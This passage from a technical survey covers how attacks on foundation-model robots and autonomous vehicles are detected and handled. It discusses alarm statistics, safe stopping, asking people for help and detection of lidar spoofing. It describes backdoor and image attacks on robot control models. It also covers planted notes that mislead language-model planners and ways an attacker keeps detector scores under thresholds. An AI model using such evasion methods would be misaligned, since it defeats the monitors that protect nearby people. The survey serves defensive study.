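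An attacker can also tamper with the calibration. If a trigger is in the room while the owner records "normal" rollouts, the resulting high scores push the threshold up. Someone who can provoke false alarms may also annoy the owner into raising it. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* suggests adapting or refitting the threshold in long deployments, which makes sense for worn hardware but gives an attacker more chances to interfere. Another approach is to include more variation from the start, and *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether deliberately altered scenes can make failure detection more robust. Wider variation should reduce false alarms, but it may also make an attack look normal.

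### Waiting for more evidence

A detector can ignore brief spikes by requiring several crossings within a window. If 5% of normal queries crossed the threshold independently, only 0.12% of five-query windows would contain three or more crossings. The real improvement would be smaller because a passing shadow can affect several queries in a row. Requiring three crossings also delays the alarm until at least the third suspicious query. Even so, Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores over a short recent period greatly reduced false alarms compared with judging each query separately, and delayed the alarm only slightly.

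The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which Yan and colleagues applied to chatbot conversations, needs no fixed window. It keeps a running total:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *a*)

Here *z*ₜ is the score at step *t*, in standard deviations above its normal level, and *a* is an allowance that the test subtracts at every step. The total starts at zero and can't become negative. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches the threshold *h*. In this invented run, *a* is 1 and *h* is 4.

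| Step | Score *z* | Calculation | Total *C* |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 − 1 is negative | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 + 2.5 − 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 + 3.0 − 1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 + 2.5 − 1 | 4.5 (alarm) |

An alarm triggered by any single score above 3.5 would have missed this attack. It would also have gone off at one harmless spike of 4.5, which adds only 3.5 to the CUSUM total and then fades.

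Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, compared five alarm rules on a wheeled off-road robot whose camera supplied two frames a second. All five rules used the same score, which estimated whether a person would soon judge it unsafe to continue, for example because of a steep slope or dense bushes. They set each threshold from two minutes of normal driving at each site, aiming for at most ten false alarms an hour.

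| Alarm rule | Hazards detected, out of 142 | False alarms per hour, range across five sites |
|---|---:|---:|
| CUSUM | 85 | 7.3 to 12.9 |
| Single frame | 53 | 0 to 17.8 |
| Moving average that favours recent frames | 37 | 5.7 to 15.9 |
| Sum over recent frames | 26 | 5.7 to 14.7 |
| Conformal martingale, a running test of whether scores still look normal | 16 | 2.4 to 19.6 |

CUSUM clearly did best here, but these hazards suit it because they build up over several seconds. A single-frame rule might detect a patch that raises the score at once just as reliably. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. One site had only 9.3 minutes of normal driving, so its rate of 12.9 an hour is based on two false alarms. Ten an hour would be intolerable in a home, where a robot running all day would raise 240 false alarms.

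### The trade between false alarms and delay

*Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) defines two averages that describe the trade-off. The average run length is how long a detector runs under normal conditions before its first false alarm. The expected detection delay is how long it takes to respond after a real change.

With CUSUM, an attack that raises the average score to *m* takes roughly *h*/(*m* − *a*) steps to trigger the alarm, where *h* is the alarm threshold. If *m* is 2, *a* is 1 and *h* is 4, the delay is four steps, and doubling *h* doubles it to eight. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) also finds that the delay grows at most linearly with the threshold. The time between false alarms grows much faster, roughly exponentially in the textbook case of independent scores, so a few extra steps of delay can prevent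 many false alarms.

Yan and colleagues cite a classical proof that CUSUM gives the shortest delay for a given false-alarm rate. The proof assumes that the distribution of scores is known before and after the change, but an attacker can choose what happens after the change. If the attacker keeps the score just below the allowance, the total rarely rises. A slow attack could also exploit a detector that keeps updating its baseline. In *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the CUSUM reference level kept updating on data from after the change, drifted towards the new conditions and stalled the test.

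TMT's average delay for DropVLA on new tasks is 5.68 queries. If we assume, since these figures don't come from the TMT experiments, that the robot makes two queries a second and its arm moves at 0.25 metres a second, the delay lasts 2.8 seconds and the arm would travel 0.7 metres, enough to sweep across much of a table. The arm would reach a hand 10 centimetres away in 0.4 seconds, less than the half second between queries, so a detector that runs once per query can't prevent every collision, however good its score is.

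An average delay can also make a poor detector look fast, because it usually leaves out the attacks that the detector missed. TMT's average delay of 5.68 queries does not include the 26.4% of DropVLA rollouts in which it raised no alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* notes that a detector can get a short detection time by flagging very few rollouts, or by flagging all of them immediately.

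### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a small fleet of robots performs 200 rollouts a day and an attacker interferes with one rollout in 10,000, which is one attack every 50 days. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the share of alarms that are real:

share = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*)

In their study, the rule is about failures. For attacks, π is the share of rollouts attacked, *D* is the detection rate, and *F* is the false-alarm rate per rollout. The table shows the rule applied to two of TMT's results on new tasks.

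| Attack | Detection rate | False-alarm rate per rollout | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 1.1 a day | One in 50 days | 1.7% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 17 a day | One in 60 days | 0.1% |

The owner would deal with about 57 false alarms for each real one in the BadVLA case and about a thousand in the GoBA case. Detecting more of the attacks would hardly help, since raising the GoBA detection rate to 100% would increase the share of real alarms only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

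For half of all alarms to be real, a detector that catches every attack would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 30,000 normal rollouts without a false alarm, or 150 days of this fleet's work. Current tests are far smaller. The 0.57% rate probably comes from two false alarms in 350 rollouts, so the fleet could plausibly see anywhere from one false alarm a week to four a day.

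The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how common attacks are, which nobody knows. If an attacker interfered with one in 100 of this fleet's rollouts, 64% of alarms from the detector in the BadVLA row would be real. Failure detectors look much better by this measure because failures are common. For their targets of 20% false alarms and 35% early detection, Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 71% of alarms are real, in data where about 58% of rollouts failed. If there were one event in 10,000 rollouts, the same two rates would mean that only 0.02% of alarms were real.

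### Good separation in hindsight, frequent warnings in operation

A high AUROC can hide this problem. In Mahato and Ren's June 2026 study, a failure probe had an AUROC of 0.972 in hindsight but gave an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout with unaltered images. Probes on two other layers averaged about four.

The choice of threshold explains much of this. Mahato and Ren set it at the 95th percentile of individual step scores, not of rollout maxima, so about 5% of normal steps crossed it by design. A warning began after two crossings in a row, lasted three steps and was followed by a five-step pause. Warnings were active during 2.63% of steps, which implies rollouts of roughly 380 steps with about 19 crossings each. Requiring two crossings in a row removed many of the spikes, but not enough. A threshold based on rollout maxima would have raised fewer warnings, though it might have missed more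 failures.

The AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare the important steps are. The probe had to find a window of about 15 steps in a rollout of several hundred. It scored only 0.352 on AUPRC, a stricter measure that averages the share of flagged steps that precede a failure.

The probe did worse when its warnings affected the robot. In one test, the software replaced the robot's action with a dummy action during each warning. With a black rectangle covering part of the image, the AUROC fell to 0.815 and warnings rose to about ten per rollout. The average lead time was 182 steps, but the probe had learned to recognize only the last 20 steps before a failure, so many of these warnings were probably reactions to something other than an approaching failure, such as the rectangle.

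Mahato and Ren used the same rollouts to set the threshold and to count warnings on unaltered images, so the study has no independent false-alarm rate. They conclude that a test for real use needs new starting positions and random seeds, separate normal data for setting the threshold, and measurements of false alarms, misses and usable warning time.

### Combining detectors

If either of two detectors can raise the alarm, they catch more attacks together than alone but produce more false alarms. If both must agree, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate both fall. The table shows an invented pair of independent detectors, each with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate per rollout, in the same fleet with one attack in 10,000 rollouts.

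| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate per rollout | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One detector alone | 90% | 2% | 4 a day | 0.4% |
| Either detector | 99% | 3.96% | 8 a day | 0.2% |
| Both detectors | 81% | 0.04% | One in 12 days | 17% |

The benefit of requiring two detectors to agree depends on their making different mistakes. New lighting could raise two camera-based scores at once, and then the second detector would add little. A pair that measures different things, such as the robot's joints and the model's activations, should come closer to the figures in the table. Requiring agreement also has the same weakness as FIPER's rule, because an attacker can prevent the alarm by suppressing only one score.

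*TMT* raises an alarm if the score from either of its networks crosses that network's threshold, and the effect of combining them varies by attack. For GoBA on new tasks, adding the input network to the layer-change network raised the false alarm rate from 7.43% to 8.57% without detecting any more attacks. But a second detector can be worthwhile for speed alone. For DropVLA on familiar tasks, the input network already detected every attack by itself, and adding the layer-change network cut the average delay from 9.45 queries to 2.43 with no extra false alarms.

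When either detector can raise the alarm, the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the two separate rates, even if their false alarms are correlated. A designer who can accept a combined rate of 1% can therefore allow each detector 0.5%.

### What a detector study should report

Besides the AUROC, a useful study would report:

- The false-alarm rate per rollout and per hour of normal operation, with the number of normal rollouts behind it.
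- How the team set the threshold, and whether it used separate rollouts for training, calibration and testing.
- The detection rate for each attack at that threshold.
- The delay in seconds as well as queries, including the slowest cases, next to the share of attacks missed.
- Separate false-alarm rates for new tasks, lighting and camera positions.
- Results with no detector, and with competing detectors at the same measured false-alarm rate. A badly tuned baseline can make a new detector look better than it is.
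- Results against an attacker who knows the score, the threshold and any rule for accumulating evidence.
- The share of alarms that would be real at several assumed attack rates.

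## What should happen after an alarm

Most alarms are likely to be false, so a robot that stopped and called a person after every one would soon become a nuisance. But a robot that only recorded alarms would not prevent any harm. Designers therefore need several responses of different severity, and software that can choose between them quickly.

### Matching the response to the alarm

The table lists six responses from mildest to most severe.

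| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event and carry on | The evidence is weak and the robot can do little harm | If the attack is real, nobody intervenes in time |
| Slow down and take more images | The evidence is weak, but a person or something fragile is nearby | The task takes longer |
| Ask a person to confirm | The instruction or plan is in doubt and the robot can wait safely | It interrupts someone, who may not know the answer |
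| Switch to a simpler, trusted controller | The evidence is strong, but the robot must keep balancing or holding something | The controller needs inputs that the attacker hasn't corrupted |
| Stop | Harm is close and the robot can stop safely | Stopping can cause a fall or give the attacker what they want |
| Lock out until someone has inspected the robot | Someone may have changed the software or the model, or the alarm keeps returning | The robot may be out of use for days |

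A simple rule connects the detector's certainty with the harm at stake. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *H* the harm a response would prevent and *C* what the response costs, including any harm it causes, then the response is worthwhile when

*pH* > *C*

If one rollout in 10,000 is attacked, TMT's results on BadVLA give a *p* of about 1.7%, so the harm a response would prevent in a real attack must be at least 58 times the harm the response causes. This easily justifies slowing down for three seconds beside a child, but not locking out a warehouse robot for a day to save a mug.

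*H* can change from second to second as the robot's surroundings change. Ma and colleagues observe that robots seldom pass uncertainty from perception to planning and control, so they often continue when they should slow down or look again. A detector's score can help only if the software that controls the robot's speed receives it. The running total in a CUSUM test suits graded responses because a designer can set a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for stopping. Masking part of the image and using RoboGuard's replacement plan are other mild responses, since they let the task continue.

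### Why stopping can cause harm

Most industrial machines become safe when they lose power. An arm bolted to the floor brakes to a standstill, but a walking robot falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). The safe state for a walking robot is standing upright, which requires working motors and a working balance controller.

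A Siemens team built a stopping system for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. When a person crosses a light curtain, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless message, and software on the robot signals the balance controller to halt the robot. The robot then stays still until an operator has cleared the area and acknowledged the stop. The team also broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and in all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

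Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response time to the light curtain at about 1.1 seconds, including up to one second for the robot to halt and the usual wireless delay of at most 39 milliseconds. The system allows a delay of 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, and a delay that long would bring the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. The standard formula for placing a light curtain assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres a second, so a person could cover about two metres before the robot stopped. This is more than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards the person. An attack detector would add its own delay.

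The time a walking robot takes to stop also depends on where it is in its step. If one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put it down before it can stand still, and stopping too suddenly can make it fall.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to predict whether a G1 humanoid could stop safely at a given moment. They recorded the robot as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They loaded the recorded states into a simulator, ran the stopping procedure from each one, and labelled the result safe or unsafe. Stopping was riskiest while the robot was picking up the object or putting it down. In most unsafe cases the legs hardly moved, but the upper body hit something during the stop. The procedure moves the arms to a fixed posture regardless of what is around them.

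In five test runs on the real robot, the monitor recognized 94.1% of unsafe states but only 70.0% of safe ones. If an alarm comes at a bad moment, the robot could move its hands clear before stopping. Sun and colleagues propose such recovery movements as future work.

They also argue that a monitor tuned to recognize more than 99% of unsafe states meets the risk reduction required for SIL 2, a level in industrial safety standards. In simulation, a monitor tuned this way recognized only 62% of safe states. Ding and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, later concluded that a learned monitor can't support certification by itself. The later view is more convincing, because a safety level also depends on how often the hardware and software fail, which accuracy on test data doesn't measure.

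A fixed arm won't fall over when it stops, but it can stop in a dangerous position. If it is holding a hot pan over someone's hand, stopping there prolongs the danger, and cutting the power may loosen some grippers. Putting the pan down on a clear surface takes longer but is safer, provided the controller that does it can be trusted.

### When the attacker wants the robot to stop

Some attacks aim to keep the robot still. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used manipulated images to make VLAs stop acting and ignore further instructions. The attack succeeded 76.2% of the time on average across three models and four sets of tasks, and a single image could work with many instructions. A spoken "stop" or "move away" may therefore have no effect if it must pass through the attacked model, so the emergency stop and the manual controls need a separate route to the motors.

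*Hidden in Plain Sight* describes a test in which a printed patch sent a real robot arm to a chosen position and held it there. The arm resumed its task when the researchers removed the patch and froze again when they put it back. If a detector stopped the robot whenever a patch appeared and restarted it afterwards, an attacker could control the robot in much the same way. The alarm should therefore call a person to the robot even though it has stopped moving, and the robot should not restart just because the detector's score has dropped.

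The stop command also needs protection. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could send commands, including the emergency stop, without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. No fix was available when Spain's national cybersecurity agency published its advisory.

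### Asking a person for help

A robot that can wait safely may do better to ask than to stop. KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robots That Ask For Help*, is the best-known early method. The LLM planner writes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the planner gives each option a score between 0 and 1. KnowNo keeps every option that scores at least

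1 − *q*

where *q* comes from conformal calibration on about 400 examples with known correct answers. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose a user says "put the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, and *q* is 0.8, so options need a score of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl scores 0.93, the robot goes ahead.

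Ren and colleagues tested a real robot arm that sorted toy food. They aimed for a success rate of 75% and achieved 74%, compared with 38% without help. The robot asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. The language model, PaLM 2, is now old, and a better one should need less help.

Later work has tried to make the robot ask fewer questions and to extend the idea to VLAs, which don't produce a list of readable options. *INSIGHT* (2025) tracks the uncertainty of each token a VLA outputs and trains a network to recognize from the sequence when the robot needs help. In its tests, conformal prediction was useful mainly as a baseline. Badly chosen scores can also leave too many options in the set, so the robot asks too often. To address this, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) predicts the outcomes of possible actions, has a vision-language model describe those outcomes in words,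 and separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about which behaviour would achieve it.

The most recent of these methods, R2-VLA, estimates how far the VLA's proposed action is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran the robot with many thresholds and counted the failures. They kept only the thresholds whose failure counts would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were above the user's limit, then chose the one at which the robot asked least often. With the VLA π0-FAST, help raised average task success on LIBERO from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking equally often but at random times gave only 65.5%, so the timing mattered.

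However, the robot asked the expert at 49% of its decisions. The expert was another trained model, which could answer immediately. At two decisions a second, a person in its place would face a question almost every second. The rate was lower with the other two VLAs, at 21% and 33%, and it fell as the robot stored and reused the expert's corrections.

### Why a calibrated robot can still miss an attack

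Like the false-alarm guarantee, KnowNo's calibration holds only in familiar conditions, and an attacker can create a situation in which the model is confident and wrong. If they plant a note in the kitchen saying that the metal bowl must go in the microwave, the metal bowl's score might rise to 0.93 and the plastic bowl's fall to 0.04. Only one option then remains, so the robot microwaves the metal bowl without asking for help.

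*ENCP* (2026), which calibrates requests for help from robots that navigate buildings, identifies a related limitation that arises when a model puts nearly all its probability on one action. Prompt injection and backdoors can be designed to make a model do this. R2-VLA might do somewhat better because it predicts the error in an action instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. But its predictor reads the VLA's internal representations, which an attack can also change, and Liu and colleagues did not test it against attacks.

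Asking a person what to do also makes the robot's security depend partly on who answers. Ren and colleagues assume that this person is honest and that the robot has described the objects correctly. A robot in a public place might ask the attacker, and even the owner can choose badly if the question repeats a false claim from a planted note. The software should therefore check who is answering and show that person the original instruction and the camera image along with the question.

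### Preparing a fallback before the alarm

A fast-moving robot can't wait for a person, or even for a large language model. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes AESOP, a system that combines a fast detector with a slower model. An object detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The anomaly score depends on how similar this embedding is to the closest ones from normal operation. The fast detector can run 20 times a second on the robot's own computer.

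Sinha and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of normal observations would cross it. At 20 checks a second, that would be about one false alarm a second if the observations were independent. Each alarm only triggers a query to a larger language model about whether the robot should continue or go to one of several safe places. The rate would be far too high if each alarm called a person instead.

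Meanwhile, the robot follows a path that keeps those places within reach. In the simulation, a delivery drone could land in a car park or a field. After an alarm, it flew for up to 1.5 seconds along a path shared by both routes, usually slowing down, and headed for the site the language model chose once the model had responded. The drone reached the chosen site in all 500 scenarios, compared with 23% for a planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the model's delay and 15% for one that started planning only after the danger appeared.

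The 100% figure is how often the drone reached the place the model chose, whether or not that choice was right. In a separate text-based test with an aircraft, GPT-4 correctly judged whether an anomaly called for a fallback in 90% of cases. The 100% result also depends on the model answering within 1.5 seconds. On the real drone's computer, GPT-3.5 Turbo took an average of 3.1 seconds to answer with step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. A drone flying at the simulated drone's average speed of 2.5 metres a second would travel 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4.

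Some of the same researchers later moved the slow reasoning to before the alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, FORTRESS. During normal flight, a vision-language model looks for possible landing places, which takes about six seconds. Another model lists likely dangers, such as high temperature or an injured worker, in 4 to 16 seconds. When an alarm comes, the robot only has to compare nearby objects with this list, which takes about 0.01 seconds, and plan a route, which takes about 1.3 seconds.

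The comparison with the list isn't always reliable. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, its balanced accuracy was 90% with one embedding model but 66% with another. FORTRESS also needs people to describe suitable kinds of fallback in advance, and its landing places can't move. It is designed to prevent failures and doesn't yet help a robot that is already failing.

AESOP and FORTRESS both respond to unusual scenes, but neither team tested its system against an attacker. A planted sign could lead AESOP's language model to judge the scene safe, or lead FORTRESS to treat a dangerous roof as a good landing place. A fallback controller meant to handle attacks should rely on information the suspect input can't change. For example, if the alarm concerns the camera, a robot arm could use its joint readings to retrace its last few movements, with force limits in case something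 has moved into its path.

### What an alert should contain and who should receive it

An alert has to tell each recipient what they can do. The table suggests a division for a robot in a home or workplace.

| Recipient | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Keep clear or press the stop button | Whether the robot may still move, through a light, a sound and a few plain words |
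| Operator | Confirm the task, take over or keep the robot stopped | What the robot is doing and holding, what triggered the alarm, and how the robot has already responded |
| Security team | Look for tampering and check other robots | The images, instructions, scores, thresholds, motor commands, logins and software versions, all with times |
| Manufacturer | Find the flaw, fix it and warn other owners | The model and firmware versions and a record that lets engineers reproduce the event |

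The alarm message should describe only what the detector measured. "Camera image doesn't match the arm's position" is better than "attack detected", and the operator can check it by looking at the camera.

Images from a home can be private, so the manufacturer should receive them only when investigators need them. The robot should also send a copy of the record to another machine immediately, because an attacker who controls the robot could delete the original. If a language model sorts the alerts, it must treat any recorded instructions as evidence rather than follow them. Otherwise, an attacker could use a planted note to attack the security team's software too.

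### What frequent false alarms do to operators

People adapt to unreliable alarms by ignoring many of them. In laboratory experiments by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that a warning system with many false alarms harmed people's overall performance more than one that missed events. False alarms made people respond less readily to warnings and rely less on the system when it was silent.

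These studies did not involve attacks on robots, but if very few alarms are real and robot operators respond to about that share of them, they will probably ignore a real one. A robot should therefore handle weak evidence itself, by slowing down or looking again, and interrupt a person only when that person has a decision to make. It can combine repeated alarms with the same cause into one alert. Tests should measure interruptions per hour as well as detection rates, and should use human operators because simulated experts don't get tired.

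### Attacks that bypass the model

An attacker who takes over the robot's computer doesn't need to deceive its model. In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed flaws in the Unitree G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid in the stopping experiments. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, which credits Laflamme, says someone within Bluetooth range could gain full control without pairing or a password. The Spanish agency INCIBE rates the flaw as high severity in *CVE-2026-76640* (2026). According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the attack could reach the computer that controls the robot's walking.

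An attacker with full control of the robot can send movement commands without using the model, so a detector that examines instructions, images or activations would have nothing to find. The attacker might also switch the detector off or block its alerts. In the system that Ding and colleagues built, the software that receives the message to stop safely runs on the G1's ordinary onboard computer, so an intruder there could presumably make the robot ignore the message.

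Alerts should also cover unexpected logins, new wireless connections, changed firmware and motor commands that don't match any output from the model. A separate device should watch for a regular signal from the detector and raise the alarm if the signal stops. After a takeover, the robot should stay locked out until someone has reinstalled its software from a trusted source and changed its passwords and keys, because the intruder's software may still be there after a restart.

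Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree corrected a related fault in its cloud service in July and released firmware on September 1 that should block the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it. Many robots have no such fix. In a new public database of security flaws, only 127 of 255 robot-specific entries had a confirmed fix, and 167 describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything.

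### Legal duties for robot makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of connected products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents from September 11, 2026. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users. The reporting duty covers products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 2027.

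A detector's alarm alone doesn't start these deadlines. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A single high score would rarely be enough evidence, but it might be when combined with a recorded intrusion. Laflamme's disclosure would not have started the deadlines either, because it came two weeks before the duty began and a researcher's demonstration on his own robots would not have counted as malicious use.

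The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from January 20, 2027. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard, and machines to collect evidence of interventions in software that matters for safety. Autonomous mobile machines must also alert a supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention. These rules give manufacturers a legal reason to keep good logs and send useful alerts, but they don't set a detection rate or limit the number of false alarms.

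ISO 10218:2025, the revised international standard for industrial robots, adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. The standard is voluntary, though manufacturers often use such standards to show they comply with the law. Ding and colleagues point out that the standard assumes a robot becomes safe when it stops or loses power. No dedicated standard yet covers how a walking industrial robot should stop without falling.

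## How autonomous vehicles detect attacks on their sensors

Researchers were already detecting sensor attacks on cars and drones before robots built on foundation models became common. An autonomous car typically carries cameras, radar, a satellite receiver and lidar, which fires laser pulses and times their return. Each lidar scan produces a point cloud, a set of points where the pulses hit something. Radar, which uses radio waves, gives less detail than lidar but works in fog and measures speed directly. The car's software combines these measurements into a list of nearby objects, each with a box around it and a class such as "car" or "person", and then plans a path. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) points out that each stage relies on the output of the one before, so a false object can make the car brake.

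Most of the well-known detectors date from 2018 to 2023. Much of the newer work describes attacks designed to get past them.

### Agreement between sensors

If an attacker creates a phantom car in the lidar data, it should be missing from the camera image. To compare the two, software projects the lidar's three-dimensional box into the image and measures how well it overlaps with the camera's box:

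*IoU* = shared area / combined area

If two boxes each cover 10,000 pixels and share 8,000, their combined area is 12,000 pixels and the ratio of shared to combined area is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would treat them as one object. An unmatched box is suspicious but often has a harmless cause, such as a camera that can't pick out a dark car at night.

Engineers call this way of combining sensors "fusion", and they use it mainly to perceive the road more accurately. Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 attack studies from 2019 to 2025 and found that few had examined fusion. They also report that no defences check whether sensors are consistent with each other, which is slightly too strong because some of the detectors below do compare sensors. Still, most of the evidence on fusion comes from attacks.

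In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false objects into the camera images and lidar data of 400 recorded street scenes and fooled a modern perception model in 85.5% of them. The result shows that sensor fusion offers little protection when the data from two sensors contain the same false object. Khan and Hasan did not build the equipment that a real attack would need, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to create matching false objects in the camera and lidar data of a moving car.

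Sometimes an attacker needs to deceive only one sensor. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so false lidar points in front of or behind a real car can still line up with the car's box in the image. Khan, Islam and Hasan call this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that a box in an image covers. They also cite objects designed to interfere with camera, lidar and radar at once. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) also includes attacks that interfere with timing. A delayed lidar scan contains only genuine points, so it looks normal by itself, but it puts moving objects in the wrong place when the software combines it with a current image.

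Satellite position has a similar weakness. Many cars combine it with lidar and motion sensors in a Kalman filter, which decides how far to move its estimate towards each new reading. In one dimension, the weight on the reading is

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the variance of the current estimate and *R* the variance of the satellite reading. If *P* is 0.01 m² and *R* is 0.09 m², the weight is 0.1, and a reading that is wrong by one metre moves the estimate by 10 centimetres. If the other sensors become uncertain and *P* rises to 0.81 m², the same reading moves it by 90 centimetres. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, showed that false satellite signals could exploit such a system. After at most half a day of preparation, their attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average.

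A car can also detect an attack by comparing its data with another car's. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes software that compares lidar scans from neighbouring vehicles to find false or missing obstacles, estimates where the real ones are, and steers around them. The method relies on attackers usually being able to spoof only one vehicle's lidar at a time. It works only if another suitably equipped car is nearby and sends genuine data.

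### Whether a lidar car blocks the beam

A real car close to the lidar produces about 2,000 points. Published attacks typically add no more than 200, yet that can be enough to create a phantom car. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that detection networks learn to accept cars with few points because real cars also produce few when they are far away or partly hidden. The networks in the study did not check whether a car with few points was distant or had anything in front of it.

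CARLO, the detector in the same paper, uses the fact that a solid car blocks laser light. Its faster test looks at the region of space that the suspect box covers from the lidar's position:

*g* = points behind the box / all points in the region

If a real car produces 1,900 points and another 100 lie behind it, *g* is 0.05. If a phantom has 60 points and 240 lie behind it, *g* is 0.8, because most of the laser pulses went straight through. Points from the road surface blur this difference, so CARLO gives unclear cases a slower test. It divides the box into small cells and calculates the share that laser pulses crossed without hitting anything:

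*f* = empty cells / all cells

The lidar can detect the empty space inside a phantom car, which it can't do with a real one. The slower test takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, but CARLO uses it only for unclear cases, so the average is 8.5 milliseconds.

In the original tests, CARLO reduced the success rate of the strongest attacks from over 95% to below 9.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it flagged were fake, but this figure depends on how common fakes are. If every scan contained one fake object, a precision of 99.5% and a detection rate of 95% would imply one false alarm in about 210 scans, or one every 21 seconds at ten scans a second. The real cars that CARLO wrongly flagged were all at least 40 metres away, so the errors matter less in a city than on a motorway.

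In *Exorcising "Wraith"* (2023), Xiao, Pan and colleagues tested CARLO and other defences against three kinds of attack. The best of these defences removed less than 30% of the phantom cars. Their own defence removed at least 70% in most cases and reduced normal performance by a similar amount. It uses the relation between an object's distance and its point density. A phantom has to be close to make the vehicle brake, but a real car at that distance has far more points than the attacker can add.

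A simple rule about density would also delete real cars that are partly hidden. Xiao and colleagues therefore divide the space into vertical columns and train a small network to classify whether the points in each column belong to a real object, given their distance. The training uses normal driving data, without examples of attacks. The software then deletes the object in a suspect box if the share of columns classified as real is below a limit. For example, if the network classifies only 6 of 20 columns as real, the share is 0.3, and with a limit of 0.5 the software deletes the object.

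The defence worked fairly well against an attacker who knew the network and its parameters, reducing the attack's success rate from 45% to 12% on one lidar model. Xiao and colleagues also added it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In simulation, it stopped all the phantoms and added about 9 milliseconds to each detection.

Deleting an object is risky if the object is real. Xiao and colleagues argue that occasional mistakes do little harm because tracking software usually needs six frames to accept a new object but keeps an existing one for 60 frames (two seconds at 30 frames a second) after it disappears. This protects against isolated errors, but it doesn't help much if the network misjudges the same half-hidden car in frame after frame, or deletes one that has just come round a corner.

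### Whether an object has a believable history

Phantom objects often appear suddenly, and *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) looks for this directly in the lidar points. It uses the last ten frames to estimate how the points are moving, then shifts the old points to where they should be now. It then adds the new frame and groups nearby points into clusters. A real car's cluster contains both old and new points, while a phantom's contains only new ones.

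The table compares ADoPT with CARLO and with 3D-TC2, an earlier detector that compares the predicted movement of boxes. The first four rows cover dense phantoms of up to 200 points, and the last two cover sparse ones of up to 64 points. All rates are per frame.

| Result | ADoPT | 3D-TC2 | CARLO |
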